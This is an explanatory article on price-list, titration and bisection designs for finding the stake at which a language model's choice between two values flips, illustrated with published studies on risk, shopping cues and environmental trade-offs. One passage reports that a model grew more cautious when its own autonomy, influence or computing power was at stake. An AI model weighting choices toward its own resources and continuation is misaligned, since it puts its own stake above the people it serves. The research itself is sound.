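# Titration, staircase and price list designs for finding where a language model's value choice flips

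## What a flip point is and how a dilemma becomes a graded question

A language model sometimes has to choose between two things that people value, such as keeping a secret and preventing a loss, or telling the truth and protecting its user's interests. The choice can depend on the stake, which is the quantity on one side that an experimenter varies, such as dollars lost or lives saved. The flip point is the stake at which the model switches from mostly choosing one option to mostly choosing the other. Two models that both "value confidentiality" can have very different flip points. One may reveal a secret to prevent a loss of $500, while the other may do so only to prevent a loss of $5 million.

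The methods for finding a flip point come from research on people. Behavioural economists used them to find the price at which a buyer stops buying. Psychophysicists, who study how sensation depends on the strength of a stimulus, used them to find how loud a tone must be before a listener hears it. Both vary one quantity, collect simple answers and work out where the answers change.

### From a dilemma to a series of questions

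An experimenter turns a dilemma into a graded question by writing one scenario with two fixed options and varying one number. Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2026) built a set of dilemmas this way in *Think Before You Lie*. In one of them, a manager praises the user for an analysis that a teammate produced, and the model can recommend correcting the manager or accepting the praise. Honesty will cost the user a raise, and the six versions of the question differ only in its size: $1,000, $5,000, $10,000, $20,000, $50,000 or $100,000. When the models answered without reasoning first, the honest option was the more probable one about 80% of the time, and its probability tended to fall as the cost rose.

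Nothing else of moral weight should change along with the stake. In *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026) raise the stakes along one dimension at a time because people dispute how to trade one kind of good against another. Along a single dimension, they argue, a coherent model may keep the same choice throughout or change it at some threshold, but it may not switch back and forth. In one scenario, a support agent decides whether to recommend a more expensive plan to a confused elderly customer. The extra price rises over five levels, from an insignificant fee to half the customer's monthly pension. Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended the plan in 96% of runs at the lowest level and 2% at the highest, so its choice flips somewhere in between. Another scenario, a chemical spill, ranges from a contained breach to a poisoned wildlife reserve and a nearby school.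 Those levels have an order but no obvious midpoint, and a search that tests midpoints works better with a stake that has a unit.

In this invented example, a client has told a model something in confidence, and a stranger will lose X dollars unless the model discloses it. The experimenter varies X from $10 to $10 million.

Multiplying the stake by ten at each step covers the whole range with seven questions. With equal steps of $1 million, every question but the first would have a stake of $1 million or more, and a model that flips at around $16,000 would give the same answer to all of those. Experimenters often space stakes logarithmically for this reason. A convenient scale is s = log10 X, on which $10 becomes 1, $1,000 becomes 3 and $10 million becomes 7.

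Some evidence also suggests that ratios suit the way models handle quantities. Under Weber's law, the smallest difference people can notice is a constant fraction of the magnitude. Cacioli (2026), in *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, found a similar pattern inside small open models from the Llama and Mistral families. The distances between their internal representations of numbers, durations and lengths fitted a logarithmic scale better than a linear one in every layer tested. The models' behaviour fitted the pattern less reliably. The Llama model could tell two quantities apart at a difference of about 20%, which is in the human range, but the Mistral model showed no such threshold, and both performed at chance when comparing durations or lengths. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) reports that models compare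 quantities less accurately when the two are close, and that one small model's internal state encoded the difference between the quantities' logarithms more accurately than the difference in plain units.

Neither result proves that a model weighs dollars logarithmically when it makes a moral choice. An experimenter can check this against the data, as *PriceBench* (2026) does for models that book hotels. It considers a linear price term, a logarithmic one in which each extra dollar counts for less as the price rises, and a flexible one whose shape is estimated from the data.

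Logarithmic steps don't have to land on powers of ten, and it is better if they don't, because some models treat those amounts differently. In *Cash or Comfort?*, Cedro, Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues (2025) offered models money in return for having their user wait, walk, go hungry or endure pain. Some models tended to reject offers of exactly €10, €100 or €1,000, even though they accepted smaller and larger amounts. DeepSeek V3 and Llama 3.3 70B showed this most clearly. If all the stakes were round sums like these, the effect would distort every step.

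### The choice curve

A model's answer can differ from one run to the next, because the program draws its words at random from a probability distribution. At each stake, then, there is a probability of choosing a given option. The choice curve is that probability as a function of the stake. For the invented model it is

P(disclose) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s − 4.2)/0.2)).

This is a logistic curve, an S-shape that climbs from near 0 to near 1. At s = 4.2 the exponent is zero and the probability is exactly one half, so the flip point is 10^4.2, or about $15,850. Four other stakes show how the curve behaves on either side:

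| Loss to the stranger | s | (s − 4.2)/0.2 | P(disclose) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 3.00 | −6.0 | 0.2% |
| $10,000 | 4.00 | −1.0 | 27% |
| $20,000 | 4.30 | 0.5 | 62% |
| $100,000 | 5.00 | 4.0 | 98% |

The 0.2 in the formula is b, the spread of the choice curve, which measures how wide a range of stakes the change in choice covers. With b = 0.2, the probability of disclosure rises from 10% at about $5,800 to 90% at about $43,600, a factor of 7.6 in stakes. With b = 0.02, the same rise would occur between about $14,300 and $17,500. The general form replaces 4.2 with m, the logarithm of the flip point, and 0.2 with b. The log odds of disclosure, the logarithm of P/(1 − P), then equal (s − m)/b, a straight line that crosses zero at the flip point.

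Cedro and colleagues measured such curves by offering six models 100 logarithmically spaced rewards between €0.10 and €1,000. They repeated each question five times and fitted a logistic curve to the yes and no answers. They defined the price of an hour's wait as the reward at which the fitted curve reached 50%, which was €0.20 for Gemini 2.0 Flash, €5.32 for GPT-4o and €11.09 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Newer models have since replaced all three, so these figures illustrate the method better than they describe current systems. Some models never flipped within this range for at least one kind of discomfort.

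The flip point describes behaviour, and it serves as an estimate of the indifference point, the stake at which the chooser values both options equally. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) in effect equates the two, since it places indifference where the log odds of the two answers cross zero. That works if any randomness in the choice favours neither option. There are two common departures from this condition, and in both the flip point can differ from the indifference point.

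One is position bias, a tendency to choose an option because of its position in the prompt. Yuan and colleagues found that their models favoured the option listed last. Suppose the invented model has this bias, and listing disclosure last adds 1 to the log odds that the model chooses it. The flip point then drops by b, from s = 4.2 to s = 4.0, or $10,000. With disclosure listed first, it rises to about $25,100. The model still weighs the secret against the loss in the same way. Yuan and colleagues put the options in random order, which balances out the bias over many questions, while *PriceBench* estimates it as a separate constant in its formula.

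The other departure is the lapse, an answer that has nothing to do with the stake. Psychophysicists allow for it by letting the curve level off short of 0 and 1, as *A Costly-information Foundation for Psychometric Curves* (2026) sets out:

p(t) = γ + (1 − γ − κ) F(t),

where t is the strength of the stimulus, F is the S-shaped curve, γ is the height at which it starts and κ is how far below 1 it stops. Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, carry the idea over to language models, with one parameter for how closely choices follow preferences and another for the probability of picking an action at random. Random picks between two options make γ and κ equal and leave the 50% point where it was. One-sided lapses move it. If the invented model kept the confidence in one query out of ten whatever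 the loss, its measured flip point would rise to about $17,600, although the other nine answers followed the same curve as before.

### Sharp and gradual choosers

A sharp chooser always gives the same answer at a given stake. Its choice curve is a step, with a spread of almost zero, so asking once at a stake is enough to learn its choice there. A gradual chooser gives answers that vary between samples over a range of stakes. The invented model is gradual: at $10,000 it mostly keeps the confidence, but it answers "disclose" 27 times in 100. An experimenter who asked once, got "disclose" and treated it as the model's usual choice would place the flip point too low.

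Real models seem to differ widely in this respect. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) had models choose between a gamble and a sure amount. When each question stood alone, gpt-5-nano took the gamble in 99.9% of trials where it had the higher expected value (its average payoff over many plays) and in 0.2% of trials where it had the lower. For gpt-4o-mini the shares were 83% and 54%. These figures pool many different gambles, so they do not isolate the variation between samples. A model that always gave the same answer to a given gamble, but followed some rule other than expected value, could also produce middling shares. Libert and colleagues used a cleaner test, repeating each wording and level 100 times. In a scenario about disclosing a company's data policy, six of nine models stayed close to an even split.

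The spread depends partly on the test's settings. One of these is temperature, which controls how much randomness goes into each word a model produces. If the answer is a single letter with no reasoning before it, sampling at temperature T divides the log odds by T, so the spread becomes b times T and the flip point doesn't change. The invented model at half the temperature would have a spread of 0.1 and would still flip at $15,850. No such simple rule applies to longer answers, because the randomness also changes the text that leads up to the decision. In a simulated insider-trading case, Libert and colleagues found that DeepSeek V3.1 broke the rules in 5.3% of runs at temperature 0 and 53.3% at 0.6, with the rate falling again at higher temperatures. A flip point is therefore specific to a model's settings and prompt as well as to the model.

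### Why the designs ask for choices

The model can also be asked for the amount outright. For the secret, this would take one query instead of a whole series. *Artificial Finance* (2025) includes a question of this type, which asks the model for the payment one year from now that would be as attractive as $100 today. However, models' stated amounts are often inconsistent with one another, and often point to a different option from the one the model picks when it has to choose.

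Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, tested whether the amounts a model states are consistent with each other. They gave six models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, a short description of a user's preferences and asked two kinds of questions about flights, apartments and hotel rooms. First, they asked for the most the user would pay for an item. They also showed two items with their prices and asked how much the second price would have to change to make the user indifferent between them. The answers to the first question should determine the answer to the second. Suppose a model estimates that the user would pay at most $400 for one flight and $500 for another, and the tickets cost $220 and $360. The first flight leaves the user $180 better off and the second $140, so the second ticket would have to be $40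 cheaper to make the user indifferent.

Ford and colleagues put 300 such queries to each model 15 times, each time in a new conversation. They then looked for the set of item values that best reproduced the model's average answers. Five of the six models failed this test in all nine combinations of domain and user description, and the sixth, Qwen 3.6 27B, failed in four. With the best set of values, the typical misfit was still 1.6 to 6.1% of the price for flights and apartments and 19 to 45% for hotels. In direct comparisons between the two kinds of query, the answers differed by more than sampling error in 20 to 42 of 48 cases, depending on the model, and clearly favoured opposite offers in one to six. More repetition would not help, because averaging removes the scatter around a model's mean answers but not the disagreement between those means.

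That study did not include plain two-option choices, so it cannot show that choices would have done better. A preregistered and still preliminary experiment with 25,920 model calls compared choices with prices directly. It tested Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek V4-Pro, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and GPT-5.5, using a design from 1970s studies of human gamblers. Each of 28 pairs contained a safer bet with a good chance of a modest prize and a long shot with a small chance of a large one. In separate conversations, the models chose between the two bets, priced the safer bet and priced the long shot. Eight more pairs, in which one bet was plainly better, served as a check. The experiment asked every question ten times in each of three prompt formats, at each model's lowest and highest reasoning settings.

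The rate of inconsistency between choices and prices is p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q, where p is the share of runs in which the model chooses the safer bet and q is the probability that it prices the safer bet higher, with ties split evenly. With p = 0.8 and q = 0.35, the rate is 0.59. In the main format, it averaged 48.4% at the lowest reasoning settings and 30.7% at the highest. In most of the inconsistent cases, models chose the safer bet but put the higher price on the long shot (38.9% and 25.4%, respectively). The rate was low on the check pairs, so a general inability to compare gambles does not explain the result.

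Randomness alone can produce a high disagreement rate. A model that chose by coin toss in both tasks would have a rate of 50%. The absolute difference between p and q is more informative. It is the least disagreement that the two shares allow, and it would be zero for the coin-tossing model. In the experiment, it averaged 34.2% at the lowest settings and 27.1% at the highest.

Research on people shows why even that figure needs care. In *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise*, O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues (2026) collected 323 earlier experiments on choices and valuations and added 424 from newer data. In some 70 to 80% of them, people favoured the safer option more often when choosing than when stating values. Their model shows that stable preferences can produce this gap if one task is noisier than the other. Under its basic assumptions, a person with stable preferences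 must have probabilities of favouring the safer option that are on the same side of one half in both tasks. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6 would meet this requirement, but 0.8 and 0.35 would not. For most of the experiments, O'Donoghue and colleagues could not reject stable preferences from the overall shares. When they used linked answers from the same people and stronger assumptions, they rejected stable preferences in roughly 80% of 84 groupings, but with no consistent direction. The averages from the 25,920 calls similarly don't show how many pairs had majorities on opposite sides, but they do show that the amount a model states is an unreliable guide to what it will choose.

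A flip point is a claim about choices, so it is better to ask a model to choose than to state an amount. A series of choices also reveals the spread, which a single stated amount cannot. But choices have weaknesses too, including sensitivity to wording. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (Reusens, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) inferred from models' choices how much extra they would pay for features of a hotel room, and the estimates varied widely when the question was reworded.

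### Three designs and how to compare them

A price list presents the choice at every stake on a ladder, a set of stakes that the experimenter fixes in advance. Titration instead adjusts the stake after each answer to approach indifference. One form of titration, bisection, tests the middle of the remaining range and discards half of that range after each answer. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) uses up to 20 bisection steps to find the later payment for which a model gives up a smaller immediate one. Another form, the staircase, moves the stake one step up or down after each answer and stays near the flip point once it gets there.

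One standard for comparing the designs is the number of queries, which must be multiplied by the number of dilemmas, wordings and models to get the size of the full test. Another is the effect of one question on the next. In a shared context, where all the questions appear in one conversation or prompt, earlier stakes and answers can influence later answers. A fresh context, with a new conversation for each question, prevents that, although in a titration a chance answer still determines which stake comes next. The third standard is precision, or how close the estimate is to the indifference point. On a logarithmic scale, an error of a given size in s changes the dollar estimate by a fixed ratio. For the invented model, whose indifference point is $15,850, an error of 0.1 in s gives an estimate of about $12,600 or $20,000.

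## Price lists: asking at every stake on a fixed ladder

The best-known price list comes from Holt and Laury's *Risk Aversion and Incentive Effects* (2002), in which 212 people, most of them students, made ten choices, one per row, between two lotteries. Option A paid either $2.00 or $1.60, and option B paid either $3.85 or $0.10. Within a row, both options had the same chance of paying their higher amount. That chance rose from 10% in the first row to 100% in the last. After the subjects had chosen in every row, a random draw decided which row they played for money.

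| Row | Chance of the higher payoff | Average payoff of A | Average payoff of B | A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | $1.64 | $0.475 | $1.165 |
| 2 | 20% | $1.68 | $0.850 | $0.830 |
| 3 | 30% | $1.72 | $1.225 | $0.495 |
| 4 | 40% | $1.76 | $1.600 | $0.160 |
| 5 | 50% | $1.80 | $1.975 | −$0.175 |
| 6 | 60% | $1.84 | $2.350 | −$0.510 |
| 7 | 70% | $1.88 | $2.725 | −$0.845 |
| 8 | 80% | $1.92 | $3.100 | −$1.180 |
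| 9 | 90% | $1.96 | $3.475 | −$1.515 |
| 10 | 100% | $2.00 | $3.850 | −$1.850 |

Option A's average payoff rises slowly from row to row because its two payoffs are close together, while option B's rises quickly. If p is the chance of the higher payoff, the averages are 1.60 + 0.40p for A and 0.10 + 3.75p for B. They are equal at p = 1.50/3.35, or about 0.448, which falls between rows 4 and 5. A risk-neutral person, who cares only about the average payoff, therefore chooses A in rows 1 to 4 and B from row 5 on. In the last row both payoffs are certain and B pays more, so even the most cautious person should have switched to B by then.

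A risk-averse person stays with A longer. Holt and Laury converted the number of A choices into a range for a coefficient r, assuming that the value of x dollars is x^(1−r)/(1−r). The coefficient is zero for a risk-neutral person and higher for more cautious people. A person who chooses A six times before switching has an r between 0.41, which would make them indifferent in row 6, and 0.68, which would make them indifferent in row 7. With payoffs of a few dollars, about two thirds of the subjects chose A more than four times.

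A list for a value dilemma works in the same way, with the stranger's loss growing from row to row.

### Three ways to answer a list

Andersen, Harrison, Lau and Rutström compared three formats in *Elicitation Using Multiple Price List Formats* (2006). In the first, the person chooses in every row, as Holt and Laury's subjects did. In the second, the person picks the row where they want to switch, and the experimenter fills in the other answers. The third starts with an ordinary list, then gives a finer list within the interval where the person switched.

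Using a second, finer list saves a lot of questions. A risk-neutral person switches between 40% and 50% on Holt and Laury's list. A second list could run from 41% to 49% in steps of one percentage point, and the same person would switch between 44% and 45%. The two lists together have 19 rows, whereas a single list with one-point steps would need 100. But if a stray choice on the first list puts the switch in the wrong interval, the second list covers a range that doesn't contain the flip point.

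Asking for a single switching row guarantees one switch point, but it hides any inconsistency that asking row by row would expose. Naming a row is also close to stating an amount, and the amounts that language models state often disagree with their choices. The row-by-row format is therefore safer to use with language models, although the answers can also depend on whether the rows appear together or separately.

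### Choosers who switch more than once

People answering a price list are expected to switch only once, but some switch back. In the first list with small payoffs, 28 of Holt and Laury's 212 subjects (13%) switched back from B to A at least once. In the final list, after more practice, 14 did (7%). The rate was between 8 and 10% when the payoffs were large but hypothetical. Fewer than a quarter of those who switched back did so more than once.

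Suppose someone chooses A in rows 1 to 4, B in row 5, A again in row 6 and B from row 7 on. The first switch implies an r between −0.15 and 0.15, which is roughly risk-neutral, and the last implies an r between 0.41 and 0.68. Holt and Laury instead counted all the A choices, and the five here give a range of 0.15 to 0.41. They chose this rule because even people who switched back usually had a clear dividing line, with only a few stray answers on either side. Leaving these people out raised the average number of A choices slightly in some treatments, typically by less than 0.2, but the estimate for one person can depend heavily on the rule.

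A language model with stable preferences can still switch back because its answers are probabilistic. The invented model discloses the secret with a probability of 27% when the loss is $10,000, 50% at $15,850 and 73% at $25,100. If an experimenter asks once at each of these three stakes, there is a 27% chance that the model discloses at a lower loss and then keeps the secret at a higher one. A finer ladder produces more of these apparent contradictions, even though the probability of disclosing rises smoothly with the loss.

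Repeating each question separates the two cases. If a model's choice shifts gradually, the share of "disclose" answers will rise steadily from rung to rung once there are enough repeats. A dip that persists after many repeats is evidence that the model's probability of answering "disclose" falls from one rung to the next, which Libert and colleagues regard as incoherent.

### Choosing the range, the spacing and the repeats

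The ladder's range has to contain the flip point. If the ladder for the invented model stopped at $10,000, the model would still keep the secret in most of its answers at that stake. The flip point would then be censored, meaning the experimenter would know only that it lies above $10,000. Experimenters can also use the ends of the ladder to check that subjects understand the task. In Holt and Laury's last row, option B is obviously better, so a subject who still prefers A there has probably misunderstood.

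The spacing and the number of rungs determine how much the answers can reveal. On a ladder with steps of a factor of ten, the invented model discloses in 27% of answers at $10,000 and 98% at $100,000. The simplest way to read this is as a switching interval: the flip point lies somewhere between those two stakes. Interpolation goes further and draws a straight line between the two shares to see where it passes 50%. On the logarithmic scale s, that is

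s = 4 + (0.50 − 0.27)/(0.98 − 0.27) = 4.32,

or about $21,100. The true flip point is $15,850, so the estimate is a third too high. The error arises because the choice curve bends between the rungs and the line does not. With an extra rung at s = 4.5 (about $31,600), where the model discloses in 82% of answers, interpolation gives about $16,200. A fitted logistic curve uses the shares at all rungs, and here it would recover the true value even from the coarse ladder if the shares contained no sampling error.

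Measured shares contain sampling error, which repeats reduce. If the true share is 27%, the share in 24 answers will typically be off by about nine percentage points, and the share in 50 answers by about six. If a model switches abruptly from one option to the other, more repeats add almost nothing, and the queries are better used on extra rungs near the flip point. Experimenters rarely know in advance how abruptly a model switches, so a small pilot with a few repeats at widely spaced rungs is a sensible start.

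### Sure tokens against a gamble

*Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026), from the research organisation Rethink Priorities, applies this method to language models. In the basic question, the model plays a choice game and must pick either a sure number of tokens or a 50% chance of 20 tokens and otherwise nothing. The tokens have no stated use. The sure amount runs from 5 to 15 in steps of one, and the model answers each of the eleven questions 50 times. The sure amount is listed first in half of the prompts. The model sees each question separately, with no hint that it belongs to a list.

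The flip point here is a sure amount of tokens, which estimates the gamble's certainty equivalent. Mikaelson and colleagues calculate it from a fitted logistic curve.

The gamble pays 10 tokens on average, so a risk-neutral model has no reason to prefer either option when the sure amount is also 10. The measured flip point for GPT-5.6 Sol was 9.50, with a 95% interval from 9.02 to 9.98. The method returns these values when a model always gambles against a sure 9 tokens and always takes a sure 10. Any steep curve that crosses 50% between those two rungs fits such answers, so the estimate falls in the middle and the interval covers nearly the whole gap. A result of 9.50 therefore means that the model chose the option with the higher average payoff and took the sure amount when the two were tied. If it had gambled on the tie, the result would have been 10.50.

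Mikaelson and colleagues then varied who would receive the tokens. The model decided for itself, for a human whose preferences it had to estimate, or for another AI on the same terms. Five of nine models distinguished between these beneficiaries:

| Model | Flip point for itself | For a human | For another AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 9.10 | 7.98 | 9.48 |
| Kimi K3 | 9.60 | 7.76 | 9.18 |
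| GLM-5.2 | 9.50 | 8.34 | 9.58 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 9.50 | 9.10 | 9.50 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 10.44 | 9.58 | 9.86 |

A lower flip point means more caution. All five models were most cautious when they decided for a human. Offered a gamble worth 10 tokens on average, Kimi K3 switched to the certain payment at about 7.8 tokens when deciding for a human and about 9.6 when deciding for itself. The flip points of the other four (Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek V4 Pro) stayed between 9.46 and 9.64 whoever received the tokens.

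A model that always picks the option with the higher average payoff can have a flip point anywhere from 9.5 to 10.5, depending on how often it gambles at 10 tokens, where the averages are equal. All three of Llama's flip points in the table fall in this range, so the differences between them may reflect only how it breaks the tie. When Kimi, GLM and Opus decide for a human, their flip points are well below this range, so they are giving up some of the average payoff for certainty.

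In a further step, the prompt linked the tokens to a consequence. For an AI recipient, more tokens would mean more computing power or stronger steering of its future answers towards helpful behaviour. A human recipient would get $10 per token. Of the 42 comparisons that passed the quality checks, 20 showed a reliable shift, 18 of them towards the sure amount. Opus 5's flip point moved by 1.06 tokens when the steering of its own answers was at stake, and GPT-5.6 Sol's did not move. For Gemini, deciding for a human lowered the flip point by 0.39 tokens and attaching money lowered it by another 0.67, for a total of 1.06.

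A separate experiment used dollars and much larger stakes. The gamble had equal chances of paying half or one and a half times its average, and the average rose from $10 to $10 million. At each level, Mikaelson and colleagues spaced 41 sure amounts evenly from the lower payoff to the higher one and asked each question 50 times. At the top level, the gamble paid $5 million or $15 million, so the sure amounts rose in steps of $250,000. Any coherent chooser should switch within this range, because nobody should refuse a sure amount equal to the gamble's best outcome or prefer one equal to its worst.

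Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash flipped about 5% below the gamble's average payoff at $10 and about 15% below it at $10 million. At the highest stakes, they would take roughly $8.5 million for certain over a gamble worth $10 million on average. Claude Sonnet 5 went from 10% to 24% below, and GPT-5.6 Sol from zero to about 8%. Qwen3-8B and Llama 4 Maverick stayed within 4% of the average at every level. A flip point measured at one scale can't be assumed to hold at others, even for GPT-5.6 Sol, which was steady with tokens.

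The cause of this change is unclear. Mikaelson and colleagues suggest that the larger models may reproduce human behaviour from their training data, or that safety training makes them more careful when more is at stake. Comparing the models with people is not straightforward. When Holt and Laury multiplied their payoffs by 20, 50 or 90, people became much more cautious if the money was real but changed little if it was hypothetical. The models' dollars were always hypothetical, but their stakes grew by a factor of a million, far more than Holt and Laury tried.

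Newer models also tend to follow the averages more closely. Among OpenAI's full-size models, the flip point on the token ladder rose from 7.57 for GPT-4.1 to 9.29 for GPT-5.1 and 9.49 for GPT-5.6. To find out why, Mikaelson and colleagues had two other models classify the reasoning in 13,538 answers that went against the higher average, along with a sample of answers that followed it. The answers came from realistic scenarios and from token gambles with money attached. Most of the older models had calculated the averages correctly but chose based on the story instead, which was less common in the newer models. Among GPT answers that followed the averages, the share that never engaged with the scenario rose from 35% to 93% between generations.

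A flip point at the average payoff may show that the model applied a formula, so it is weak evidence of how the model would weigh two values that share no unit. No such formula settles, for example, whether to break a confidence to prevent a $10,000 loss. Claude Opus 5 was the exception among the leading models, because realistic scenarios made it more cautious than the bare numbers did in nine of 13 cases, most of all when its own autonomy, influence, energy or computing power was at stake.

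Opus 5 also switched its choice more gradually than the three other leading models tested for consistency. Its flip point had a spread of 0.31 tokens, scaled to a single run through the list, compared with at most 0.03 for GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.6. Fifty repeats per rung were useful for Opus 5 but largely redundant for the others.

### What a sales pitch is worth

A price list can also put a price on something that has no obvious unit. In *A Cue's Hidden Price*, Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) studied AI models that shop for a user. They looked at how much a seller can sway a model's recommendation by adding a sentence to a product's description, such as a claim that the product is a bestseller. They call such a sentence a cue.

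Buecheler and colleagues show the model two products with the same price, rating, number of reviews and specifications, only one of which has the cue. They then raise the price of that product by 0, 2, 4, 6, 8, 12, 18 or 26%. The flip point is the premium at which the model chooses the product with the cue only half the time. The premiums are closest together near zero because most of the flip points lie there. At each premium, the model makes 24 choices for each of six product pairs. The cue appears on each product and in each position equally often, so that a preference for one product or for the first option is not mistaken for an effect of the cue.

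Results for headphones with GPT-4o, the study's reference model, show why a whole ladder is better than a single question:

| Sentence added to the description | Chosen at equal price | Flip point |
|---|---|---|
| "Our best-selling model, chosen by over 10,000 customers." | 100% | 12.9% |
| A neutral remark about the serial number | about 100% | 2.0% |
| "Only a few left in stock." | 95% | 1.6% |
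| "9 out of 10 buyers keep it." (the other product: "1 out of 10 buyers returns it.") | 72% | 22.3% |

At equal prices, the bestseller claim and the neutral remark about the serial number looked equally effective. On the price ladder, the model stopped choosing the product with the serial number remark at a premium of about 2%, but kept choosing the bestseller up to a premium of almost 13%, or about $17 on a $130 pair of headphones. In all, Buecheler and colleagues found six cues that GPT-4o favoured at least 95% of the time at equal prices, with flip points ranging from 1.6% to 21.4%.

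The ranking at equal price can even be the reverse of the ranking by flip point. The model chose the "few left in stock" product more often than the "9 out of 10" product when prices were equal, but it stopped choosing the first product at a far smaller premium. Testing a moral dilemma at a single stake can also hide differences, since models with very different flip points may all keep the secret when the loss is $10.

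The price premium also depended on the claim. Weak popularity claims were worth around 1%, while the strongest, "chosen by over 100,000 customers", was worth 21.4%. "Recommended by coffee experts" was worth 21.6% on a coffee machine, but "recommended by audio experts" was worth only 1.9% on the same machines. Restating a percentage as a fraction had no effect. Jev, a model that returns a probability for each option instead of a written answer, also chose several cued products every time at equal price and stopped choosing them at very different premiums.

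Buecheler and colleagues estimated flip points by interpolating between neighbouring premiums. They preferred this to fitting a curve because many of their shares stayed at 100% over several rungs, which can distort a logistic fit. Where both methods found a crossing, they agreed to within about three percentage points. If a curve crossed 50% more than once, they took the first downward crossing. This choice made little difference because 79 of 84 curves crossed once or not at all, and the other five hovered within five points of 50%. Claude Haiku's share for the bestseller claim touched exactly 50%, rose again and then fell for good. The study's rule gave a flip point of 9.8%, whereas taking the first touch would have given 6.0%. The proportion of curves with repeated crossings is not comparable with the 13% of Holt and Laury's subjects who switched back, since each curve here averages many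 answers at every rung.

Some flip points lay outside the ladder. For coffee machines, GPT-4o still favoured the "9 out of 10" product at a premium of 26%, so 26% is only a lower bound on the flip point. At the other end, Claude Sonnet chose the product with few left in stock only 19% of the time at equal price. The cue counted against the product, but the ladder contained no discounts, so it couldn't measure by how much.

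Comparing models raises a deeper problem, which Buecheler and colleagues express in a formula. Suppose the share of choices for the cued product is

S(g) = F(δ − λg),

where g is the premium, δ is the pull of the cue, λ is the model's sensitivity to price and F is an S-shaped curve that equals one half at zero. The flip point is then δ/λ. A cue with a pull of 3 in a model with a sensitivity of 0.2 per percentage point has a flip point of 15%. So does a cue with half that pull in a model that is half as sensitive to price.

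To measure price sensitivity, they offered each model two products without a cue, identical except that one cost 10% more. GPT-4o chose the more expensive one 1% of the time, GPT-4o mini 35% and Amazon's Nova Micro 44%. Nova Micro also kept choosing the bestseller at more than twice the price of its rival, in large part because price had so little effect on its choices. For Claude Sonnet, by contrast, an expert's recommendation offset a price difference of only 1.6%, mainly because the model reacted so strongly to price.

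The example of the secret has the same ambiguity. A model that discloses only when the stranger would lose $5 million may value confidentiality highly or give little weight to a stranger's losses. An experimenter could run a similar control by leaving out the secret and asking the model to choose between preventing a smaller loss and preventing a larger one at some fixed cost.

A flip point averaged over several items can also hide large differences between them. For the bestseller claim, the pooled estimate was 12.9%, but the estimates for the six pairs of headphones ranged from 10.0% to more than 26%. Buecheler and colleagues therefore trust the rankings and rough sizes of their flip points more than the exact percentages. Their text models are also several generations old, so the individual figures are less useful than the method.

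### Money against an environmental cause

Abels and colleagues used price lists to study how a model trades off two values, its own payoff and the environment. In one list of ten rows, the model chooses between p tokens for itself and 10 tokens for a non-profit that supports an environmental cause, and p changes from row to row. A second list fixes the model's own payment at 5 tokens and varies the amount that goes to the cause. The third list is like the first, except that the 10 environmental tokens pay for retiring emission permits so that no polluter can use them. The model answers each whole list in one conversation.

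Two of these lists measure the same exchange rate from opposite sides. Let ρ be the number of its own tokens the model would give up to deliver one token to the cause. In the first list, the model is indifferent when p = 10ρ, so if it flips at 6 tokens, ρ is 0.6. In the second list, it is indifferent when the cause receives 5/ρ tokens, so a model with ρ = 0.6 should flip at about 8.3. A clear mismatch, which a single list can't show, would mean that the weight the model gives to the environment depends on which side of the choice varies.

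Abels and colleagues combined the list rows with the answers to twelve other tests of social and environmental preferences, rather than reporting separate flip points for the lists. From the combined data, they estimated one set of weights for each model under each instruction about what to value. They tested Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen3.8 27B with 24 such instructions and with none. Preferences estimated from the full set of tests did not consistently predict what the models did in three games where their own earnings could conflict with a partner's earnings or the environment. Estimates from one game did have some predictive value in the others. Because the lists made up only three of the fifteen tests, it is unclear how well a flip point from the environmental lists alone would have predicted the models' choices.

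## Bisection: halving the range after each answer

Many of the questions in a ladder have nearly certain answers. The invented model almost never discloses the secret over a loss of $100 and almost always does over a loss of $1 million, but a full ladder tests both. Bisection uses each answer to choose the next stake, so the stakes it tests are soon close to the flip point.

For the model with the secret, the search runs as follows:

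1. Choose a lower end at which the model should keep the secret and an upper end at which it should disclose it. Here these are s = 1 ($10) and s = 7 ($10 million).
2. Ask at the midpoint, s = 4 ($10,000).
3. If the model discloses, make the midpoint the new upper end. If it keeps the secret, make the midpoint the new lower end.
4. Go back to step 2 unless the distance between the ends has fallen to a tolerance set in advance. In that case, stop and take the midpoint of the remaining range as the estimate.

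Each answer halves the range, so a starting width of 6 log10 units shrinks to 6/2^n after n answers. After five answers the width is 0.19, which means the upper end is about 1.5 times the lower end in dollars. After ten it is 0.006, and the two ends differ by 1.4%. Narrowing the range to within 0.1 takes six answers, whereas a ladder with rungs 0.1 apart would have 61 rungs.

Bisection has to halve the range on a logarithmic scale, because halving it in dollars would leave it over $300,000 wide after five correct answers.

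The midpoint is the natural place to ask if the experimenter has no idea where the flip point lies. If they have some evidence, such as the flip points of similar models, the median of their probability distribution for the flip point is a better choice. *Bayesian Binary Search* (2024) describes this variant, in which each question splits the probability in half instead of the range, and each answer reduces the probability on one side to zero.

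### Titration in research on people

Researchers who study how people value delayed rewards often use bisection. In *Age, income, and the discounting of delayed and probabilistic rewards*, people chose six times between a fixed later payment and a smaller immediate one. If the later payment was $2,500 in a year, the immediate offer started at $1,250. Someone who preferred to wait was then offered $1,875, and if they took that, the next offer was $1,563. Six exact halvings narrow the initial $2,500 range to about $39. *Impulsivity and cigarette smoking* attributes the procedure to Du and colleagues and applies it to rewards of $100, starting from $50.

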